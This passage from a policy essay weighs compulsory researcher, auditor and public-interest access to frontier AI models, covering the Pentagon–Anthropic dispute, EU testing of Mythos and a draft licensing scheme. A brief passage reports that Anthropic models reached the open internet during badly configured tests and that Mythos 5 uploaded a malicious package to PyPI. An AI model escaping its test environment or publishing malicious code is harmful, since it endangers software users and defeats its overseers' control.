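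A statutory safe harbour would come closest to the older compulsory licences, because it would permit people to use something they can already reach. It would place little burden on developers and wouldn't expose their weights. But it would give researchers AL1 access at most, and an ordinary account usually offers less than that.

### Leaks and staff time

Developers' strongest objection to deeper access is that it creates more ways for secrets to escape. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for RUSI that Google supported, list seven risks:

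- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with it
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen passwords or keys
- accounts that stay open after the work ends

Evaluators are smaller than the companies they examine and may be easier to attack. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and run up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

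The usual safeguard is structured access, which keeps the weights on the developer's computers. As with the stolen key, a thief can then use the model only until someone cancels the key. OpenAI is also giving Transluce devices and workspace on site. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should see only what their task requires, and that the developer should record what they open.

These measures don't stop people from remembering what they learned. OpenAI's programme and the committee that oversees Google's search remedy both have cooling-off periods. These work less well for METR, which examines both Anthropic and OpenAI and needs experience of frontier models to be useful to either. Separate teams for each company would reduce the risk of passing information between them, but would make it somewhat harder for METR to compare the two.

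Charnock and colleagues also argue that because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits may outweigh the costs. This argument is weaker than it seems, since a company volunteers when it can choose the evaluator, the timing and the terms, and a legal duty would take away some of those choices.

The other objection is staff time, since someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and check reports for secrets. Charnock and colleagues think that standard terms and a single contact person would help. The burden depends mostly on how many people are entitled to access. Suppose each evaluation takes half of one engineer's time for 20 business days. Four evaluators would then take 40 working days, a very small burden for a company the size of OpenAI. Two hundred universities, each with its own project, would take 2,000 working days a year, or about nine full-time engineers.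 The largest developers could afford that, but they would also have to supply the computing power, and frontier engineers are hard to hire. A right for every qualified researcher would therefore need a fee, a queue or a limit on numbers, while a duty to admit a few auditors probably would not.

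## Governments' demands for frontier models in 2026

In 2026 governments also wanted frontier models for their own purposes, and the two main disputes both involved Anthropic. The US Defense Department already used the company's model Claude but wanted its restrictions lifted. The European Union wanted to test Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking, so that it could prepare for attacks.

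### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision. These terms caused no trouble at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force. In July 2025, the Pentagon also signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

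That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

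Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon did not use the Defense Production Act.

The Pentagon already had Claude and lacked only permission for the uses that Anthropic restricted. The two restrictions were purely contractual, and the court found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. Removing them by law would have resembled granting an ordinary patent licence.

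### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which dates from 1950, during the Korean War, lets the president direct private companies for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government's legal position depends on what it demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the article treats the government's arguments fairly.

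| Demand | Power in the Act | Is the law settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Priority orders | Yes |
| Supply Claude without the contract's restrictions | Priority orders, or compelled contracts and allocation | No, though the broad wording may favour the government |
| Retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards | Compelled contracts and allocation | No, and the government's case is weaker |

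Agencies regularly use priority orders to buy products, including software. A priority order for Claude would put the government's requests ahead of other customers' requests for the same service. Federal rules also bar companies from charging more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one, so a tribunal doesn't need to set the price.

The president can also use the Act to make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium. The government has barely used that power since, so courts have said little about its limits.

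If the government had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions, it could have argued that this was the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could have answered that the restrictions were part of the service and that the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand something a company doesn't sell. The regulations give Anthropic some support, because they normally let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms. But the Commerce Department can override both exceptions, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this wording arguably favours the government.

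Anthropic's terms also varied by customer, which makes it harder to describe any one set of restrictions as part of the product. It already allowed the Pentagon to do things that ordinary customers couldn't, such as offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's best reply would be that it had never given the Pentagon terms without these two restrictions.

An order to retrain Claude would look much more like a demand for a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts tend to be sceptical when officials claim very broad powers from unclear wording. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the government relied on a much vaguer statute there. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether a developer's training choices are protected speech,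 which the Supreme Court hasn't decided.

The Defense Production Act also grants milder, information-gathering powers that are closer to an audit. The Biden administration used them to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an order that has since been rescinded. Republicans called even this reporting requirement an overreach.

No court has ruled on whether the US government can compel a developer to supply a model. Wilfully disobeying such an order is a crime, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it. The uncertainty can put pressure on a company, because it has to decide whether to accept the government's terms before it knows whether the threatened order would be lawful.

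The compulsion powers are also temporary. Congress had extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reports that a stopgap budget bill then kept the Act in force. That bill became law on 2 September and runs until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act is still in force in early December, but these powers will lapse within days unless Congress renews them again.

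### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors, in a district court in San Francisco. It had to challenge the other, made under a 2018 law on supply chain security, in the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
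| 26 March | San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's ban |
| 8 April | Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Struck down the first designation and blocked the wider bans |
| 25 September | Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

In April the Washington judges refused Anthropic's request but agreed to hear the case quickly. They compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

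Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, then largely dropped that argument. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act a few days before the designation. Using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

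The Washington court had to apply a broader definition of risk. The 2018 law covers the danger that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length.

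This reasoning applies to compulsory access generally. A user who removes every contractual restriction still depends on what the developer builds into the next version. Even a copy of the weights would not help for long if the user needs a model that keeps up with its rivals.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law was aimed at deception and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). I find her reading more convincing, since Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow.

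On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 20 November 2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Of the two designations, only the one under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

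In effect, the two designations let the Pentagon, as a large customer, stop buying from Anthropic and make its own suppliers stop too, but they did not give it anything. Still, the threat of exclusion can push a company to accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being blacklisted.

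As with Bayer in 2001, the government could turn to other suppliers. No other company could supply Claude itself, as generic manufacturers can supply a drug, but other developers' models were a reasonable substitute for many purposes. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcements. These alternatives made it easier for the government to drop Anthropic, but they would also have made it harder to claim that national defence required Claude in particular.

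### Limits on military use

The Pentagon's main argument is about accountability. AFPI, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, backed the government in the Washington case. Its fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company can decline the government's business, but can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The Washington majority also worried that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation, which is hard for a buyer to check in advance. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes government lawyers who called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them like ordinary hardware.

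Amodei did not claim a right to direct military operations, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it seems to.

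Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, unless no other model would do. Anthropic's first objection is partly a factual claim that an independent evaluator could test by measuring how often the model makes serious mistakes. Its second objection is about what the law should allow, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress should decide that rather than leave it to a contract dispute.

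Older compulsory licences gave owners little say over who used their work. That was tolerable for songs, because a bad recording does little harm. But the owner of a frontier model may know more than anyone else about how it fails, and some of the owner's objections will be safety warnings.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company let only selected organisations use the model, which at first did not include ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes the dispute that followed.

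In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Around the start of June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access.

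The American export order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, which would have included most of ENISA's staff, from using Mythos 5. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that ENISA was testing the model, so the order must no longer have been preventing access by then. It isn't clear how much the order delayed ENISA's access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access to it within about a week.

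By then the Commission could also have demanded access under Article 92 of the AI Act. It had said that it would seek access if necessary, but it hasn't said whether this or the political pressure influenced Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, ENISA got access by agreement. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a developer would respond to a formal demand, or whether it would go to court first.

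Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing. Anthropic has separately released a restricted model, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. If ENISA has a version that refuses to write attack code, it can find out how easily someone could get around the refusals. It would learn much less about what a thief could do with the weights, because a thief could train the refusals away. It is also unclear what the EU would do if the tests revealed a serious problem.

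### Protection from attack and the danger of spread

The European case for access is partly about equal protection. When an organisation with Mythos finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, the repair also protects Europeans. But an American company has little reason to look for flaws in a program that only German hospitals use, and the hospitals can't look for them without the model. If criminals later obtain a similar model, the hospitals will be an easy target.

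Giving ENISA access solves only part of this problem. The agency can test how dangerous the model is and warn governments what to expect. To repair the hospitals' software, it would have to run the model on that software or let someone else do so. Under the three purposes for access, testing the model is close to an audit, while repairing software is public interest use, which would need many more users.

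More users also mean more ways for the model to escape or be misused. Finding a vulnerability can lead to a patch or an attack, so a leaked account could help a criminal almost as much as a legitimate one helps a hospital. These risks justify vetting users and keeping the weights on the developer's computers, but they are a weak reason to exclude a public cybersecurity agency while private companies have access, unless the agency's security is worse than theirs.

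Keeping the model inside the company also carries risks. In the week that ENISA's access became public, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software that programmers download. These incidents strengthen Europe's case for having its own testers examine the model, but they also show what could happen if an outside tester configured a test badly.

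### When one government forbids what another demands

The United States had tried to control exports of AI models before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The June 2026 order went further than the 2025 rule by stopping foreigners from using two models, even through an API on American computers.

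The order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so bringing ENISA's staff to an office in California would not have given them access. Anthropic could not easily have separated its American customers from the rest, which is probably why it shut out all of them.

In June the Commission could not yet demand access, so Anthropic did not face contradictory legal orders. Since August, a developer could face them if the Commission demanded access to a model under Article 92 while a similar American order was in force. Refusing the Commission could bring a fine of up to 3 percent of revenue, or $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in revenue. Deliberately breaking American export controls can bring up to twenty years in prison, so an American developer would almost certainly obey its own government and dispute the European fine.

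The Commission might be able to appoint American experts to carry out the tests. That could satisfy an order that only barred foreigners from using the model, although sending detailed results to Brussels might need separate permission. If the US government also banned sending those results, the Commission could still keep the model off the European market, but doing so would not help it learn how to defend against someone else's use of the model.

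Medicine has a partial precedent for this problem. Rwanda could import its HIV tablets only because Canada licensed their manufacture for export, but a treaty set the rules for both countries. No equivalent treaty covers frontier models, so a European right of access to an American model depends in practice on American consent.

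## What a compulsory licence for frontier models would have to contain

Very few published proposals would require developers to license frontier models. Most related proposals concern companies that already buy API access and fear losing it. Most terms of a licence for researchers, auditors and public services would have to come from older compulsory licensing regimes.

### Proposals to treat models as essential

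*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes that Congress require developers to treat similar API customers alike in access, speed, price and quality. Its main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own coding tool to protect from competition.

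The proposed rule would have forbidden the cut-off. Developers could still turn away criminals and customers who pose security risks, and could sell different tiers of service at different prices.

Ramzanali and Rajan list seven other publications that discuss similar rules. One of them, Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), compares models to electricity, which American utilities must sell to similar customers at the same price. It also points to the essential facilities doctrine, under which a court can make a monopolist share something that competitors in a neighbouring market need. *Magill* is a leading European case of this kind.

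Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, wants European courts to apply that doctrine to AI models sparingly, so that developers still have a reason to improve them. A court would order access only if objective evidence ruled out every explanation for the refusal except a wish to exclude competitors. Windsurf would probably have lost under this test, because Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships.

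Zapata Sevilla also cites a 2021 paper from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, which raised the possibility of compulsory licences for AI models as research tools. It warned that alternative models might make such licences unjustifiable. That is a good objection when the licensee is a hospital, which can choose among several developers, but not when it is an auditor, who can't find out whether Claude is safe by testing a different model.

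A duty to treat customers equally would not help the auditor much either, because it covers only what a developer already sells, and developers don't sell versions of their models that never refuse a request.

### A draft with three licences

Auditing, safety research and public interest use need different terms, so the draft below has a separate licence for each. Each entry lists the regime its terms come from.

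| | Auditing | Safety research | Public interest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer plans to release a frontier model or starts using it internally, extending the rule that pesticide makers must register before selling | A regulator approves a project, as with platform data in the EU | Negotiations have failed, as under TRIPS, and no comparable model is available |
| Scope | White-box tests on the developer's computers, plus internal test results, similar to what Google's technical committee can examine | Grey-box access and further training in a secure environment, like the EU's for platform data | The ordinary model through an API, the way competitors get Google's search results |
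| Eligible users | Auditors chosen by the regulator, with cooling-off periods like those for Google's committee | Research organisations with no commercial interest in the project, as with platform data | Named public bodies and non-profits, much as Thailand licensed drugs for its public health service |
| Permitted use | Checking safety claims, with the main safety findings made public, as with pesticides | One project with free publication, as with platform data | The licensee's own services, up to a fixed volume, like the tablets for Rwanda |
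| Price | Cost recovery, as for Google's search data in Europe | Cost recovery above a free allowance, because platform data are free | The best price any comparable customer pays, as for Google's search results |
| Administrator | A safety regulator, like the EPA for pesticides | A regulator that also hears the developer's objections, as with platform data | A tribunal if the parties can't agree, as for British television listings |

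The audit licence is the easiest to run because it has few users. Tying it to a new model's release also makes a takings claim less likely to succeed. Internal use is harder to cover because a developer that only uses a model itself isn't asking the government for permission to sell anything. But if internal use didn't trigger the licence, audits would miss the period before release that worries Apollo.

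To help manage leaks, Hurel and colleagues list the security risks of six types of access, which range from sending the model ordinary requests to accessing the computers that run it. They also say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide each safeguard. A statute could use a similar list, so that a developer couldn't refuse all access because of a risk that comes with only one type.

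Safety researchers also need old models to remain available. Storing old weights costs little, but keeping a model ready to answer requests occupies chips. The law could require the developer to keep the weights for three years and run each old model for two weeks every quarter, though researchers would have to plan around those dates. The developer could limit the staff time involved by accepting a fixed number of projects at once, provided the regulator decided which came first.

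The public interest licence would rarely apply. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 percent of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. A hospital that one of them turned away could usually go to another. Fagan (2026) proposed the narrow licence for training data at risk of disappearing from the web, and would likewise use it only where bargaining fails.

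The licence would matter mostly for a model with rare abilities, such as Mythos. Developers also have the best safety reasons to restrict such models, so a public body would have to pass a security check first. The rules for that check should be public, so that a water company that failed could fix the problem or appeal. It could do little about being left off an official's private list. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

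For poorer countries, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* points to patent pools and differentiated licensing in global health. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents through one body, often on cheaper terms for poor countries. AI developers could similarly offer clinics discounted accounts through a single application. They might agree to this if the alternative were a compulsory licence, as drug companies cut prices when governments threatened to license their patents.

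### What a month-long audit would cost

Suppose a non-profit with an income of $6 million a year audits a frontier model for a month. The calculation needs several more assumptions:

- The published API price is $5 per million fragments of text sent to the model and $25 per million fragments of its answers.
- The audit sends 6 billion fragments and receives 1.2 billion, which costs $30,000 each way.
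- One of the developer's engineers spends ten days helping, at $2,000 a day.
- White-box experiments need 64 chips for 30 days, at $3 per chip per hour.
- The model cost $1 billion to develop and will earn $5 billion from sales.

| Price basis | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cost recovery, ordinary requests only | $60,000 + $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost recovery with white-box experiments | $80,000 + $138,240 | $218,240 |
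| 1% of the licensee's revenue for the month | 1% × $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Development cost, equal shares | $1 billion ÷ 2 | $500 million |
| Development cost, in proportion to use | ($60,000 ÷ $5 billion) × $1 billion | $12,000 |

The highest price is 100,000 times the lowest. The assumptions affect every figure, but most of the gap comes from the choice of method.

Charging a percentage of revenue works for cable television because a cable company earns money by showing the programmes, but an auditor's income has little to do with how much it uses the model. A university with revenue of $3 billion a year would pay $2.5 million for the same audit, 500 times as much as the non-profit.

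Splitting the development cost equally makes some sense for two pesticide companies that sell the same chemical, but less for the auditor, which isn't going to sell the model. Dividing the cost by use gives a more reasonable figure, but someone would have to estimate the model's future sales, and the developer would have to reveal what it spent, which Bayer refused to do in India.

Cost recovery needs the least secret information. The published API price includes some profit, so it overstates what the audit's requests cost the developer. But if the developer's chips are fully booked, the audit displaces paying customers, and the API price compensates for those lost sales. The regulator could set a standard daily rate for staff so that a developer couldn't discourage audits by sending large bills.

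Even a fee limited to cost recovery would take 44 percent of the non-profit's income for the month if the audit included white-box experiments. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the same sum is about three minutes' revenue. It would therefore be reasonable to charge the developer, as the American court did with Google's technical committee. The regulator would have to approve each audit's budget, because the auditor would have no reason to economise if it paid nothing.

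### Lost sales and lost weights

A royalty for songs or drugs partly compensates the owner for lost sales. An auditor or safety researcher doesn't displace any of the developer's sales, except for the chip time they use, which the price of access already covers. Sales lost because of a damaging finding wouldn't call for compensation, just as they wouldn't for a pesticide found to be harmful.

A compulsory licence for a hospital may or may not replace a sale. If the hospital already pays $2 million a year and the licence lets it pay $500,000, the developer loses $1.5 million a year. If the hospital could never have afforded the model, the developer gains $500,000 a year, less the cost of answering the hospital's requests. The draft deals with this by setting the fee at the best price a comparable customer pays, which protects the developer's income but does little for a clinic that can't afford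 that price. A lower rate would need a means test or a public subsidy.

A rival is different because it could use the same model to serve the same customers. Suppose a cloud company received a copy of the weights, took $1 billion of the developer's sales and charged those customers half as much. A 4 percent royalty like Canada's, on the resulting $500 million in sales, would bring the developer only $20 million. The draft doesn't license rivals. If a developer illegally excluded them, a competition court could order access, as in the Google case.

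Many mistakes under older regimes could also be corrected with money, as when arbitrators decided what Griffin owed for pesticide data after it had begun selling. But no later payment can bring back a stolen copy of a model's weights.

The risk grows with the number of copies. If each of 20 licensees had an independent 1 percent chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 18 percent. For this reason, none of the three licences includes a copy of the weights. If a government laboratory has a good reason to ask for a copy, such as testing a model on a classified network, a court should hear the developer's objections before the transfer.

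### Training a rival on licensed answers

A licensee could also use the model's answers to train a competing model. The audit in the price example would produce 1.2 billion fragments of text, which might be valuable to a rival. An ordinary customer could buy the same number of answers, so the licence adds risk mainly by giving access to things customers can't get, such as a version without refusals or the model's full written reasoning.

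A complete ban on training other models on a frontier model's answers would block legitimate research. A scientist may need to train a small model on a large one's answers to build a detector for lies, or to learn whether dangerous behaviours pass from one model to another. The licence should allow this within the approved project but forbid the researcher to sell the resulting model or pass it to a competitor. The answers and any models trained on them could stay in the secure environment until the regulator cleared them for release. Public interest users have less need to train models, so a complete ban would be appropriate for them, with audits like those in the European search decision.

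Developers' safeguards against distillation can interfere with research. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that researchers accused Anthropic of misleading users with hidden safeguards of this kind. Anthropic apologised and made them visible on 11 June 2026. If a safeguard silently changed a model's answers, an auditor could mistake its effects for the model's own behaviour. The licence should require the developer to tell licensees about such safeguards and switch them off for approved tests.

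### Models that change faster than the rules

American judges set song royalties for five years at a time, in proceedings that can take longer than a frontier model stays current. In May 2026, a report by Hurel and colleagues listed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples of frontier models. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra and Mythos.

The licence should apply to every model above a set level of ability, without a new decision for each. A formula should set the price, so that if the developer halves its API price, the price of requests under the licence also halves that day. A model that the developer uses only internally has no API price, so the formula could use the cost of renting the chips that run it.

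Access should also begin before the parties have settled every dispute. The developer could have ten working days to object, and the regulator another ten to decide, with only the disputed access delayed. For example, if the developer objected to showing an auditor the contents of its training data, the auditor could still start examining the model.

The threshold would still need regular revision, because one fixed at its 2026 level might cover hundreds of ordinary models within a few years. An expiry date on the threshold would force officials to update it, and current audits would not be at risk if the duty to give access had no expiry date.

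### Inspection powers and public contracts

Governments could get much of the benefit of an audit licence from a simple power of inspection, like the Commission's under the AI Act, but Britain has no such power. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee warns that this guarantees neither access before release nor action if the company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

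A month earlier, the British government had proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper reports in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that the amendment would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, and that regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and order tests of their models.

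Inspection needs no royalty and keeps the number of outsiders with access small. But, like the Commission's power, it does little for safety researchers with their own questions and nothing for a hospital that wants to use the model.

Governments can also ask for access when they buy AI services. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues thought the United States was reasonably likely to use conditions on federal contracts to oversee developers (*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, 2024). A health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy a model unless independent auditors had examined it. The developer would agree to this in advance, so a takings claim would be very unlikely to succeed, and the ministry might not need a new law.

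The weakness is that a developer can decline the contract. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though its agreement was worth up to $200 million. For a developer that earns $40 billion a year, that is half a percent of revenue. Several governments buying together would have more influence. The contract would probably not cover an internal model that the developer never offers to the government.

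### Public and open models

A publicly funded model would give researchers full access without any dispute with an owner. They could study its training from the beginning, which even the deepest audit of a finished model doesn't allow. But studying a public model can't show whether a private one is safe. Training a frontier model can also cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the public model would soon be outdated unless the government kept paying for new versions. A government could instead spend $1 billion on more than 4,500 of the white-box audits in the price example.

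Open-weight models already give scientists much of this access at no cost to the government. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness is a matter of degree and that the law should consider each component of an AI system separately. A developer could, for example, publish its safety tests while keeping its weights closed. That would help researchers improve the tests, but publishing every question would let developers train their models to pass.

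*Position* (2025) proposes a middle course between open and closed models. Developers would have to release small "analog" models, 0.5 to 5 percent of the size of their frontier models, for safety research and tool development. A model with a trillion weights would have an analog with 5 to 50 billion. The range hides the exact size of the original, and the analog would be too weak to replace it commercially. Release would become compulsory from the second year, after pilot programmes.

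Releasing a smaller analog would suit early research. A scientist could try twenty ways of detecting deception on the analog and use the research licence only to check the best two on the full model. But some dangerous abilities may appear only in the full model, so failing to find them in the analog wouldn't rule them out. Because the release would be irreversible, the developer would also have to test the analog for dangerous abilities first.

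### Whether to compel access

The best argument for compulsion is that a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse an audit. Voluntary access can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose one developer admits auditors, who find a flaw that takes a month to repair, while its rival admits nobody and releases a model with the same flaw on time. The careful developer loses a month's sales, a disadvantage that would disappear if both had a duty to admit auditors.

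Voluntary programmes have already produced critical reports, and a developer that cooperates willingly may show auditors more than the law could require. A legal duty could preserve that cooperation by setting a minimum and letting developers meet it through a voluntary programme, if the regulator approved the auditor and the terms.

Most economic arguments against compulsory licensing concern access for rivals. Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that partnerships between large platforms and AI developers are probably an efficient division of labour, and opposes regulators' plans to intervene in advance. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* warns that making platforms share data with rivals could discourage companies from building and improving AI models. These are good reasons to exclude rivals from the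 licence, but they hardly apply to an auditor that sells no competing product.

Developers might also delay models in countries that demand access. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. A law on access to frontier models can't explain the British figure, because Britain had none. The EU's stricter rules may explain part of the difference between the two figures. If an audit duty delayed a few more releases, it would mainly harm users who needed the newest model, including people who defend computer systems.

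The political objection is more serious. A government that can order access for an audit may later want the same power for other purposes. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic makes this a realistic worry, and the Stimson Center raises the possibility that measures against AI risk could also serve as political leverage over companies. The statute could list the permitted purposes and give developers a quick appeal to a court, but a later legislature could add to the list.

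This danger is smallest for audits, because an auditor who works on the developer's computers leaves with a report, not a working model. It is greatest for public interest use, because a government could claim that surveillance or warfare is in the public interest. A licence for public interest use should therefore name the permitted services, such as healthcare and the repair of public software, and expressly exclude police, intelligence and military use.
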